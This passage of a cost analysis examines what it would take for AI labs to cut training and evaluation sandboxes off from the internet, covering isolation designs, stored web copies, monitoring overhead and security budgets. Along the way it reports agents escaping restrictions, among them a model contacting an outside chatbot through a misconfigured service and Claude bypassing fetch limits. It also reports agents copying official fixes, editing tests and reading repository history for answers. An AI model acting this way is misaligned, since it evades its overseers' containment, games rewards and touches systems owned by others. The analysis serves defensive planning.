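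Airlock increased the average task time by 7 percent, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. Local time, which is the time spent on the board itself and excludes the model and remote tools, rose by 33 percent, from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds. The total rose much less because the agent spent over 70 percent of its time waiting for the model. Network tasks had the largest increase in local time, at 57 percent. In a separate speed test, the link between the two virtual machines carried 51 to 70 percent less data per second than an ordinary connection inside one machine. A tamper-proof log of the agent's actions added a further 4 percent to the total time.

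The 7 percent slowdown is only a rough guide to what a lab would lose. The board had three virtual processors, and Airlock's partner machine took one of them from the agent, so some of the slowdown comes from having less computing power. The agent also took slightly more steps in the Airlock runs. The researchers expect better results on hardware built for this kind of protection. They did not test thousands of sandboxes on one server or check whether the agent's answers were right.

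For a lab that packs its servers tightly, the partner's memory may cost more than the lost time. On the board, it took a third of the total memory. If that proportion held in a data centre, a lab would need one and a half times as many servers. Combined with the fourfold increase for microVMs, a DSec-sized unit would need 960 servers, costing $58 million to $129 million a year. The real figure is probably well below this, since a machine that only checks and forwards requests should need much less memory than one where an agent builds software. Airlock also lets approved connections through, so it would not give the lab an air gap.

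### Three designs and their prices

The cheapest design blocks outbound traffic on the machines a lab already has. At 3 million sandboxes a day and Amazon's prices, the extra start-up time costs about $90,000 a year. GPU delays might add one or two percent to training time if the lab installs its rules as Amazon does, and almost nothing if its sandboxes already have filters. The engineers will probably cost more than the extra sandbox time. Ten engineers working for six months on the rules and the tests those rules break would cost $5 million at $1 million a year each, but both the team's size and its pay are guesses.

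A lab could also move its sandboxes to a separate cluster with a single gateway to the GPUs. If it already rents enough ordinary servers, it would mainly pay for the move and the gateway. DeepSeek doesn't say how many machines its gateway uses, but ten large servers would cost at most $1.3 million a year. A lab that needs a new cluster would pay $10 million to $21.5 million a year for one of DSec's size, or up to $86 million if it ran everything in microVMs. This is not a strict air gap either, because the gateway still links the sandboxes to the GPU servers.

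A physically separate site has to include the GPUs, which makes it much more expensive. Amazon's runs used about 3.5 sandbox-hours for every GPU-hour. At that ratio, and with DeepSeek's typical sandbox lifetime, one DSec unit would supply enough sandboxes for roughly 10,000 GPUs. Renting that many B200s at Amazon's list price would cost about $1.8 billion a year. Isolation itself would add less than this to a lab's costs, because large customers negotiate discounts and a lab could move GPUs it already has.

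The more realistic extra cost is lost flexibility. GPUs on a sealed site can't serve customers when training is quiet, or help with a job elsewhere. DeepSeek routinely interrupts training jobs to keep its GPUs busy, but a closed site would have less other work to switch to. At list price, leaving 10,000 GPUs idle 1% of the time costs about $18 million a year, nearly as much as renting a DSec unit on demand. If isolation left them idle an extra 10% of the time, it would cost about $176 million a year. The site also couldn't send overflow work to the cloud, so it would need enough servers for its busiest moments. The building, the guards and the staff who carry data in and out would cost extra.

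| Design | Extra cost per year | Measured | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block outbound traffic on existing machines | About $90,000 in sandbox time, up to 1–2% of training time, perhaps $5 million once for engineers | Start-up delay and waiting times at Amazon | That other labs' delays are similar; size and pay of the team |
| Separate sandbox cluster with one gateway | Up to $1.3 million if the servers exist; $10–21.5 million for new ones; up to $86 million with microVMs | DSec's size, daily load and densities; cloud list prices | That DSec's servers match the rented ones; size of the gateway; the fourfold increase |
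| Physically separate site with GPUs | About $176 million in idle GPUs, plus the building and staff; $1.8 billion if every GPU is new | GPU list price; Amazon's ratio of sandboxes to GPUs | 10,000 GPUs; one tenth extra idle time; no discount |

A lab could use a sealed site with a strict air gap just for its most dangerous evaluations, the ones that worry security specialists most, instead of moving its whole training operation there. Twelve servers with eight B200s each would cost about $17 million a year at list price, which is about the price of one DSec unit. Whether 96 GPUs are enough depends on the size of the model and how many attempts the lab wants to run at once.

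## What do agents lose without the live internet, and what does it cost to replace?

Coding agents lose very little without the live internet, because a lab can store the packages and documentation they need. Agents that search the web or operate websites probably lose more, but there is little public evidence on how much. Storing 10 billion web pages, plus packages and task files, might cost only about $420,000 a year. Engineers' time is the larger expense, and could bring the first year's total cost to about $9 million.

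### What agents use the network for

| Use | What can replace it | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Installing packages | A stored copy | Releases newer than the copy |
| Reading documentation | A stored copy | Pages nobody saved |
| Searching the web | Saved pages with their own search index | Recent events and obscure sites |
| Operating websites | An imitation site | The variety and faults of real sites |
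| Calling online services | An imitation, for simple services | Real data and complicated services |
| Checking live prices or news, dealing with real people | Nothing | The task itself |

Packages are the easiest to replace, and OpenAI had largely done so in its chat product by January 2026. Willison (2026), in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, found that the sandbox where ChatGPT runs code blocked ordinary outbound requests. Standard package installers still worked because they went through OpenAI's curated proxies. A proxy that fetches packages on demand leaves an indirect path to the internet. Storing a complete copy of the packages removes the need for that path but takes more space.

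Saved pages work well for documentation, which changes slowly. OpenAI sells a version of ChatGPT search that uses only indexed and cached pages. Its help page, *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*, recommends the feature for stable research, but not for work that needs up-to-the-minute facts, guaranteed access to a particular web address or evidence fit for an audit. ChatGPT can open a particular address only if OpenAI has saved that page. Otherwise, the company suggests that users upload the material. A lab can do the same in training by putting the file in the sandbox with the task.

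An agent can't place an order or edit a record on a saved page, so a lab needs a working imitation of the site for those tasks. The research project WebArena built several, including a shop, a forum and a code-sharing platform, all with realistic data. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), WebArena scores an agent by its results. If the task is to create a code repository, the scoring program checks whether a suitable repository exists on the imitation site. This would be harder to check on a real site because the site's owner controls the records.

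Online services vary more in how hard they are to imitate. A currency converter is easy, since it takes a few kinds of request and returns a number. A large cloud service accepts thousands of kinds of request, and an agent will eventually send one that the imitation's builders did not expect. If the imitation then returns an error that the real service would not, the agent learns something false about the service.

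### OpenAI's stored web and Anthropic's offline tests

On 23 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it had strengthened containment for training and evaluating its frontier models, mainly by taking them off the live internet. In *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, Campbell (2026) linked this change to a series of incidents.

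Huxiu reports that OpenAI replaces the live internet with a large number of saved real web pages and an index of them. A model in training searches this index and opens the saved pages. It can still use a browser, run code and operate a computer. Each task has its own permissions, which determine the tools, files and services available, and agents meant to cooperate can share some of them. OpenAI uses this arrangement for all reinforcement learning on its frontier models.

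According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), OpenAI considers live internet access useful for teaching browsing and other web skills, but thinks it also gives a capable, misaligned agent a way to affect systems outside the company's control. OpenAI plans to keep restricting access until its safeguards are good enough to justify widening it.

OpenAI adopted its offline policy fairly quickly. It paused its main training work after a model got limited internet access on 20 September, and resumed it on 1 October with additional safeguards. The offline policy was in force by the time of the announcement, about a month after the incident. But OpenAI had used cached pages for some workloads since before July, so it was extending an existing system. A lab with no saved pages or search index would need longer.

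The new environment is still not an air gap. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that OpenAI currently considers complete isolation unfeasible because some monitoring and testing need outside connections. Huxiu lists these uses as performance measurement, logging and login management, and agents learn nothing from them. A lab can run its own logging and login servers inside a closed network, so the difficulty may lie in moving systems that OpenAI built to work over outside connections.

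Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in October that separating AI data centres from the internet would in effect require research teams to work inside them, in places such as Iowa. He was not sure that the safety benefit would justify the cost to a company that did this alone. OpenAI avoided most of that cost by cutting its agents off from the live web while keeping some of the data centre's connections.

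Anthropic had made a narrower change two weeks earlier. On 9 October it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of behaviour by its model Claude. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal effects and were much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September.

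Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The cut covers all evaluations and will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). Neither article describes a similar change to training, where OpenAI's policy matters most.

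### What it costs to store a copy

Task files are the easiest part of the storage cost to estimate. A sandbox starts from an image, a package that contains the task's code and the software it needs. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong built for training coding agents. When the researchers copied 100 task images in full, they transferred 21.6 gigabytes, an average of 216 megabytes per image. At that size, separate images for the 102,171 task workspaces that DeepSeek used in one week would take up about 22 terabytes.

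DeepSeek's images are larger, since Huang and colleagues describe those in one of their tests as "multi-gigabyte". At three gigabytes each, the images would total about 307 terabytes, slightly more than one of DeepSeek's storage servers can hold on its 20 drives of 15 terabytes each.

A lab can choose how much of the web to store. Ten billion pages would be several times what Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the public web, collects in a typical snapshot. At 100 kilobytes each, they would take up 1,000 terabytes. The table also includes a guess of 100 terabytes for packages and uses a storage price of $25 per terabyte per month, roughly what large cloud companies charge.

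| Stored material | Assumed size | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 102,171 task images of 3 gigabytes | 307 terabytes | $92,000 |
| Packages | 100 terabytes | $30,000 |
| 10 billion web pages of 100 kilobytes | 1,000 terabytes | $300,000 |
| Total | 1,407 terabytes | $422,000 |

This total is two to four percent of the yearly cost of a sandbox cluster the size of DSec. The conclusion would hold even if the assumptions were well off. Ten times as much space for packages would add $270,000 a year. Pages with pictures and scripts might average a megabyte each, which would raise the cost of the stored web to $3 million. A lab might also have paid for some of this already. DeepSeek stores petabytes of task images, and OpenAI has an index of cached pages for ChatGPT, though it may not use that index for training.

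### The engineering costs

Imitation websites could easily cost more than all the storage. If an engineer who costs $1 million a year needs a month to build one, each site costs about $83,000, and 100 sites cost $8.3 million. The build time and the number of sites are both guesses.

Agents can do some of this work. DeepSeek found it impractical to make its many training environments by hand, so it has agents build them. An agent works in a sandbox until the environment is ready, then saves a snapshot that later sandboxes can start from. DeepSeek also built an internal platform that checks the quality of these environments. Much of the expense would exist without isolation. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* points out that developers have to construct most reinforcement learning tasks from scratch. Isolation adds only the cost of imitating what the agent could otherwise have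 used online.

Saved pages also become outdated. Refreshing 10 billion of them every month would require fetching nearly 4,000 pages a second. Few tasks need this. For example, a programming task written for one version of a library can use the same documentation indefinitely. New pages can break a task if its correct answer depends on the old ones. A lab would probably refresh a small part of its collection often and keep dated copies of the rest.

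Package mirrors need to be reliable too. If one fails during training, agents fail tasks they could have solved, and the training software counts those failures as bad behaviour. Huang and colleagues run several copies of each such service behind one shared address, and network equipment moves traffic away from a broken copy within seconds. This requires extra servers and staff, but probably not many.

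Finally, the lab has to check that its tasks still work offline. In Amazon's test, blocking outbound traffic changed the verdict on 2.2 percent of official solutions. At that rate, about 2,250 of DeepSeek's 102,171 workspaces would need attention. If each took an engineer half an hour, at $500 an hour, the work would cost about $560,000. The lab can find most broken programming tasks by running the official solutions automatically. But a web research task may not have a solution that a program can run, so someone has to confirm that the saved pages contain the answer.

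Storage, 100 imitation sites and the checks would cost about $9.3 million in the first year, a little less than the lowest estimate for a DSec-sized cluster. The imitation sites account for nearly 90 percent of that. A lab that trains only coding agents could skip most of them and spend closer to $1 million.

### How much realism is lost

Amazon's test suggests that coding agents lose little. Du and colleagues add some evidence from training. They controlled their sandboxes' outbound access with a firewall that the agent could not change, and packed the software needed for grading into each task. They trained a model with three different agent programs. On a standard set of software repairs, its success rate rose from 64.0 to 70.4 percent with the first program, from 62.4 to 68.2 with the second, and from 57.2 to 66.6 with the third. So agents can improve at programming under network restrictions.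 We don't know whether the model would have improved more with open access, because the researchers did not train one that way for comparison.

There is less evidence about web agents. News coverage of OpenAI's change gives no scores for models trained before and after it. Researchers who build training systems for web research complain that the live internet makes training erratic and very expensive, but also that a small local collection cannot reproduce the experience of searching the real web. An agent that searches a small collection sees fewer irrelevant results and contradictory sources, so it may learn to trust the first plausible page it finds. This should be much less of a problem with a collection of billions of pages.

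A stored web also leaves out many of the difficulties of real websites, which may change their layout, go offline, require a login or block automated visitors. Imitation sites can include these problems, but only the ones their builders think of. A lab could find out how much this matters by running a few closely supervised live tests shortly before release. OpenAI notes that models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment training, which is a good reason to leave live tests until late.

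Safety evaluations may suffer more than training. AISI lets some agents online because real attackers have internet access. An attacker's agent could, for example, look up a newly published security flaw. A stored copy of public security databases would replace most such lookups, but it would not help an evaluator see how an agent adapts when a real target changes.

Offline testing can also miss behaviour that nobody expects. In Anthropic's October findings, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website. An offline evaluation would have revealed this only if someone had built an imitation site with such a form. Anthropic can build one now that it knows about the behaviour, but unexpected behaviour is harder to plan for. A model that recognises an imitation may also act more carefully than it would on a real site. However, when a test on a live site reveals such a problem, the problem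 has already happened on someone else's system.

### What training gains offline

Stored copies make results repeatable, which matters because of how reinforcement learning scores attempts. A model typically tries the same task several times. Du and colleagues give each attempt a reward of 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails, then calculate its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group + a tiny constant)

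Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a website goes down during three of eight attempts, those three fail, and training discourages whatever the agent did in them, even if it was sensible. If every attempt uses the same stored page, differences in reward come from the agent's choices much more often.

The same problem can arise in grading. Du and colleagues found that some of their grading programs needed network access, so a change elsewhere on the internet could alter a reward. They packed the required software into each task to make rewards reproducible, and kept it there even though the typical check took 3.8 seconds with the packed software and 2.7 without it. At Amazon's price of about 20 cents per sandbox-hour, the extra second costs about $60 per million attempts.

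Preparing files in advance can make sandboxes start faster. Du and colleagues' sandboxes typically started in about one second from a ready-made image, but took 36 seconds when the image had to be built first. The time saved is worth about $2,000 per million sandboxes. Only part of this saving is a benefit of isolation, because a lab can use ready-made images with or without the internet. But a lab that already uses them has done much of the work of going offline.

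Offline training also makes it harder for agents to look up answers. Developers often take programming tasks from public projects, where the solution is already online. Huang and colleagues saw agents search for package mirrors they could reach, use a package service to fetch code hosted on GitHub, and install newer releases in case these already contained the function they were supposed to write. Copied answers pass the tests, so training rewards agents for finding solutions instead of working them out.

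Before adding defences, Du and colleagues found that agents downloaded the official fix in 1.9 percent of attempts. If those downloads were spread evenly, about 14 percent of groups of eight attempts would include at least one. The effect on training is greatest on hard tasks. If one attempt succeeds by copying the fix and the other seven fail, the average reward is one eighth. The copied attempt scores seven eighths above the average and each failure one eighth below it, so training encourages the copying seven times as strongly as it discourages each failure.

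Blocking the network would not stop agents from finding answers inside the sandbox. Du and colleagues found agents reading the project's saved history, which can contain the fix, in 4.6 to 20.5 percent of cases, and editing the test files in 2.4 to 19.4 percent. They now hide the history while the agent works and withhold the tests until grading. A stored copy of the web can also leak answers, because the project's saved page may include the solution. One remedy is to give each task only packages and pages that predate the fix, which is easier with dated copies than on the live internet.

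### Tasks that the sandbox makes impossible

Isolation causes a different problem when a task needs something the sandbox cannot reach. The person who writes the task may assume the agent can open a certain file or database, when network rules set by someone else block it. If nobody checks the task against those rules, the agent gets an instruction it can follow only by breaking out of the sandbox.

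OpenAI's September incident began with a task of roughly this kind. Huxiu reports that researchers gave an internal model some biographical details and clues from a blog, and asked it to identify the person. The search tool it was supposed to use found no match. The model tried other search engines without success, then looked for other ways out and found a misconfigured service that let it contact an outside chatbot. It sent the chatbot the clues but never identified the person. Nobody had asked it to test the network limits. It is unclear whether the saved pages contained the answer, but the agent behaved as if they did not.

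OpenAI adopted its offline policy after months of incidents in which models it was training broke into outside systems while looking for answers to their tasks.

If all eight attempts at a task fail, the advantage formula gives each attempt an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing, which is one reason to avoid impossible tasks in training. The wasted compute costs little. Du and colleagues' attempts lasted about 15 minutes on average, so eight of them take about two sandbox-hours, or about $12 of GPU time at Amazon's list prices and ratio of sandboxes to GPUs. If 2.2 percent of DeepSeek's 102,171 workspaces held impossible tasks, running each of those tasks eight times would waste about $26,000.

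The main danger is that one attempt succeeds by getting around the restriction. Training then gives that attempt the same sevenfold reinforcement as a copied answer, and the model learns to look for ways out. A lab that seals its sandboxes without checking its tasks could therefore train agents to try to break out.

Broken tasks can also be hard to recognise. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, the average reward on test tasks fell from 0.556 to 0.150, which made the model look much worse. Their monitoring software showed that only 60 of 172 attempts had reached grading, and they traced the fault to the task setup. Their system now stops at once if a task's software fails to install, and reports a setup failure instead of giving the agent a zero.

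A lab can prevent most of these cases by testing every task inside the sealed sandbox before training starts and adding any missing files. It could also reward an agent for reporting that it cannot reach a file it needs. But if the lab rewarded these reports on every task, agents would learn to give up early, so the lab would still have to know which tasks are impossible. OpenAI said in August that it was training its models to be more honest about their limitations, which should make such reports more common.

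## How does the cost compare with spending on security, monitoring and compliance?

For a lab that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on computing, isolating its sandboxes would be a small expense. OpenAI probably pays more to monitor its agents than it would pay to block their internet access. The comparison with security budgets is weaker, because no frontier lab appears to publish what it spends on security.

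### What labs spend

The best figures come from Anthropic, which filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. It spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts costs for the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion, an annual rate of close to $40 billion.

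OpenAI's figures are less certain. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing for research and development cost about $5 billion in 2024, and cites a projection of about $9 billion for 2025. According to leaked accounts relayed in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by the financial newsletter capefearadvisors, OpenAI's total costs were $34 billion in 2025, and close to half of that was paid to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing.

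| Lab and period | Computing | All operating costs | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion for R&D, $2.7 billion to serve customers | $9.7 billion | Not public |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | $17.0 billion | Not public |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $10 billion | $17.5 billion | Not public |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion for R&D, $1.8 billion to serve customers | Not public | Not public |
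| OpenAI, 2025 | About $9 billion for R&D (projected) | $34 billion | Not public |

Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 figures from press reports and calls them "somewhat speculative". OpenAI's 2024 figures come from documents that investors saw that September, so Epoch AI had to use a projection for the last three months of the year.

A generous isolation budget would be about $100 million in the first year, enough for a new sandbox cluster the size of DeepSeek's DSec with every agent in a microVM ($86 million at most), stored copies and imitation websites ($9 million), and ten engineers for six months ($5 million). The total is about 0.25 percent of Anthropic's computing bill at the third-quarter rate. Much of the $86 million would buy servers that a lab needs for its sandboxes anyway.

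One cluster may not be enough, since DeepSeek itself runs several. Ten would cost about $875 million, or 2.2 percent of the same bill. But part of that bill pays for serving customers, which doesn't involve training sandboxes. If R&D still took 60 percent of Anthropic's computing, as it did in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate, the ten clusters would cost 3.6 percent of R&D computing. That would be a noticeable expense, but it would be unlikely to stop a training programme.

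Anthropic also pays extra to get computing quickly. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, which it says "currently costs significantly more" than its long-term contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic does not give the size of the premium, but even a tenth of that spending would be $500 million in three months, five times the generous isolation budget for a year.

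Anthropic lost $567 million from operations that quarter, mainly because of the short-term computing and $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. It could still have paid for isolation, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). A smaller developer without those reserves could reasonably conclude that isolation is too expensive.

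### Signs of what labs will pay for safety

Anthropic has published one figure for safety, which measures computing rather than money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work used about 6 percent of the company's AI R&D computing between 13 and 20 July 2026. Six percent of the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI estimates for 2025 would be about $246 million a year, and the 2026 figure should be much higher. However, one week may not be typical, and safety research is a different activity from securing a network.

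The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that labs report how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. A lab could report all three without revealing what it spends on containment. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access to internal systems and data, so the evaluators may be better able than the public to learn how much it spends.

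Security work can also delay training. Anthropic told investors it had delayed the first stage of training a new frontier model by more than a month while it strengthened its defences against theft of model weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). It did not say how much the delay cost. Its R&D computing cost about $340 million a month in 2025, so a month's delay would have wasted about that much at that year's prices if every research machine had stood idle. The actual waste was probably much smaller, because other projects could use the machines, but the company also lost a month of progress on the model.

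So at least one lab has accepted a costly delay for security, but it did so to keep thieves out, and a lab may be less willing to wait for better sandboxes. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company's October filing downplays its willingness to bear real costs for safety.

### The price of watching agents

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the inference it monitors. Inference means running a model to produce output, rather than training it.

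The system first uses small detectors to inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word fragment). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing to examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI says the overhead varies substantially between workloads. An agent that often triggers the investigators presumably costs more to monitor, and the 20 percent doesn't include the salaries of the people on call.

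OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For its Astra models, the monitoring covers all inference with tools. A spokesperson described the overhead as a cost of internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (2026) speculates that OpenAI might eventually have to raise its prices.

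Suppose an agent processes 200,000 tokens in one rollout and inference costs $1 per million tokens. Inference then costs 20 cents and monitoring 4 cents. A sandbox on a system like DSec costs one or two cents in total, so monitoring the agent costs two to four times as much as its sandbox.

Both the token count and the price are assumptions. Real prices give a wider range. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it charged $1.25 per million tokens that the model read and $10 per million that it wrote. Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic in 2025 include a gross margin of 40 percent, which implies that inference cost Anthropic about 60 percent of what customers paid. At the same margin, 200,000 GPT-5 tokens would cost OpenAI 15 cents if the agent only read and $1.20 if it only wrote.

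Amazon's training runs provide a check that doesn't depend on token prices. The GPUs for those runs cost about $430,000 at list price, and the sandboxes cost $7,000 to $17,000. Amazon used one sandbox for each attempt and another to grade it, so its 3.1 million sandboxes covered about 1.55 million attempts. If half the GPU time went to generating those attempts and the rest to updating the model, inference cost about 14 cents per attempt.

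| Basis for one rollout | Inference | Monitoring at 20% | Whole sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 tokens at an assumed $1 per million | 20 cents | 4 cents | 1–2 cents |
| 200,000 tokens at GPT-5's reading price, less margin | 15 cents | 3 cents | 1–2 cents |
| 200,000 tokens at GPT-5's writing price, less margin | $1.20 | 24 cents | 1–2 cents |
| Amazon's runs, with half of GPU time on attempts | 14 cents | 2.8 cents | 0.5–1.1 cents |

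Monitoring costs more than the entire sandbox in every row. It exceeds the cost of isolation alone by much more, since blocking outbound traffic on existing machines adds less than a hundredth of a cent in sandbox time per rollout. But microVMs could add three to six cents per sandbox, about the same as the monitoring in the first row.

A sealed site with 10,000 GPUs looks expensive by comparison, at about 16 cents per sandbox if isolation leaves the GPUs idle an extra 10 percent of the time. But monitoring at such a site would also cost more than in the first row. The GPUs cost about $1.8 billion a year at list price, and if half of their time went to rollouts, monitoring would cost about $176 million, the same as the idle time. Strict air-gapping would then cost more than monitoring because of the site's building and staff, by an amount nobody has published.

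The token count is the weakest part of this calculation. An agent rereads much of its earlier work at each step, so a long task can involve millions of tokens, most of them discounted because the system has stored the earlier results. A frontier model on a day-long task would also use far more GPU time than the small model Amazon trained on short tasks. That would raise the cost of monitoring much faster than the cost of the sandbox, which is mostly idle. But at a tenth of the assumed token price, monitoring would cost 0.4 cents, less than the sandbox.

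OpenAI spends about 20 percent as much on monitoring as on the inference it monitors, or about $200 million for every $1 billion. At on-demand prices, $200 million would rent nine clusters the size of DSec for a year. OpenAI requires both monitoring and stronger isolation for its riskiest work, so the 20 percent is mainly evidence of what a lab was willing to pay after a serious incident.

### Banks, certificates and auditors

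JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told shareholders in 2019 that the bank spent nearly $600 million a year on cybersecurity and had more than 3,000 people working on it. In 2021, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America put his bank's spending at over $1 billion a year. These amounts were about 1 percent and 1.7 percent of the banks' operating expenses, respectively.

At the same percentages, OpenAI would have spent between $340 million and $580 million on security in 2025. The generous estimate of $100 million for isolated sandboxes would take up 17 to 29 percent of that. Isolation is cheap for the company, but a head of security who had to pay for it from an existing budget would have to cut something else, which may be one reason it can seem unaffordable inside a lab. The comparison is rough because banks spend a much larger share of their money on staff and branches, while labs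 spend more on computing.

Cloud companies report larger amounts. Microsoft promised in 2021 to spend $20 billion on security over five years, and Google promised $10 billion. Those programmes include security products the companies sell and help for other organisations, so they are a misleading benchmark for a lab's internal spending.

Formal certification costs far less. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company runs its security programme in line with four international standards for information security and privacy. It supports the programme with SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an outside accountant tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. OpenAI gives no price, but these evaluations typically cost tens of thousands of dollars, and more for a large company with many systems. Approval under FedRAMP, the US government's security scheme for cloud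 services, usually costs between several hundred thousand and a few million dollars. Preparing for an assessment often takes more staff time than the assessment itself.

These certificates would be cheap for a lab, but they are weak evidence of whether an agent can escape its sandbox. An assessor checks the systems the company has put in scope against the controls that apply to them. A lab could therefore have excellent controls on customer data even though no assessor had ever examined its research sandbox.

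The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September 2026, may lead to broader checks. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

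Nobody has announced what the audits will cost, which will depend heavily on what the auditors have to examine. Twenty specialists working for six months at $1 million a year each would cost $10 million per company, while the largest public companies pay tens of millions of dollars a year for financial audits. Checking whether a lab's sandboxes have routes to the internet would probably be a small part of such an audit, and would cost much less than rebuilding the sandboxes if the auditors found one.

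### Governments that already pay for air gaps

The US government has run commercial cloud computing on air-gapped networks for more than a decade. In 2013 Amazon won a CIA contract to build a cloud for the intelligence agencies, worth up to $600 million over ten years. That is at most $60 million a year on average, less than the generous isolation budget for one sandbox cluster. In 2020 the CIA chose five companies for a successor that press reports valued at tens of billions of dollars over 15 years. In 2022 the Defense Department awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total, but these cover unclassified work as well as secret and top-secret networks.

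These contracts show that customers will pay for isolated computing at scale, but the government is also buying ordinary servers, software and support, so they don't show how much of the price comes from the isolation. Amazon does not publish prices for its secret and top-secret regions, but it does for GovCloud, a separate set of data centres for sensitive government work. Common servers there have cost about 20 to 25 percent more than in Amazon's cheapest US regions. GovCloud has internet access, so this premium is for extra controls and restricted staffing, not an air gap. A 25 percent premium would add about $5 million a year to a DSec-sized cluster at on-demand prices, or about $440 million to 10,000 GPUs.

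Amazon's more recent plans suggest a smaller premium for new construction. In November 2025 it announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI computing across GovCloud and its secret and top-secret regions, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives the same up-front cost for a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre. The match may be partly luck, since Amazon's numbers are round, include GovCloud and could cover different equipment. Still, servers account for most of the cost, so a more secure building might add only a few percent.

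Frontier models already run on these networks. Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an air-gapped government cloud in 2024, after 18 months of work, and about 10,000 people could use it. The model could read users' files and answer questions but did not learn from either, which avoided the risk that it would pick up secrets and repeat them to someone without clearance. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory used for nuclear security work.

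A finished model that serves analysts is much easier to isolate than a training run. Staff can bring the weights in once, test them and leave them unchanged for months, and the analysts and their documents are already inside the network. Reinforcement learning needs new tasks, new software and frequent changes by researchers, and it creates sandboxes in bursts of thousands. At the end, the lab has to take the trained model out of the network to sell it. Government users also accept delays and older software because the law gives them little choice, whereas a lab's researchers may move to a competitor if their tools are too frustrating.

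### RAND's security levels

The most expensive plans for isolating AI labs are meant to protect model weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND set out five security levels, each designed to stop a more capable attacker than the last.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough budget of one attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Skilled individuals | Up to $10,000 |
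| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

The budgets cover only the attacker's spending. Defence at the higher levels could cost far more, because a defender has to close every promising route and an attacker needs only one. RAND identified 38 kinds of attack, from exploiting software flaws to bribing employees and breaking into buildings. Its measures for the highest level include a completely isolated network for training and research. RAND concluded that labs could not yet reach this level and would need help from national security agencies.

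OpenAI's published measures for unreleased weights include encryption, continuous monitoring and a requirement that several people approve access. These measures are common at the lower levels too, so readers can't tell from them which level the company has reached.

There appears to be no public estimate of the total cost of SL5. Based on Epoch AI's figure for a typical data centre, SL5 measures would add $380 million per gigawatt if they raised construction costs by 1 percent, and $3.8 billion per gigawatt if they raised them by 10 percent. The actual increase could be outside that range, particularly if labs had to commission the tamper-resistant chips in the draft SL5 standard.

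Keeping agents off the internet is a separate job from reaching SL5. A lab could block its sandboxes' outbound traffic for a few million dollars, probably hundreds of times less than SL5 would cost.

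## Which paths to the internet were left open in 2026, and was it to save money?

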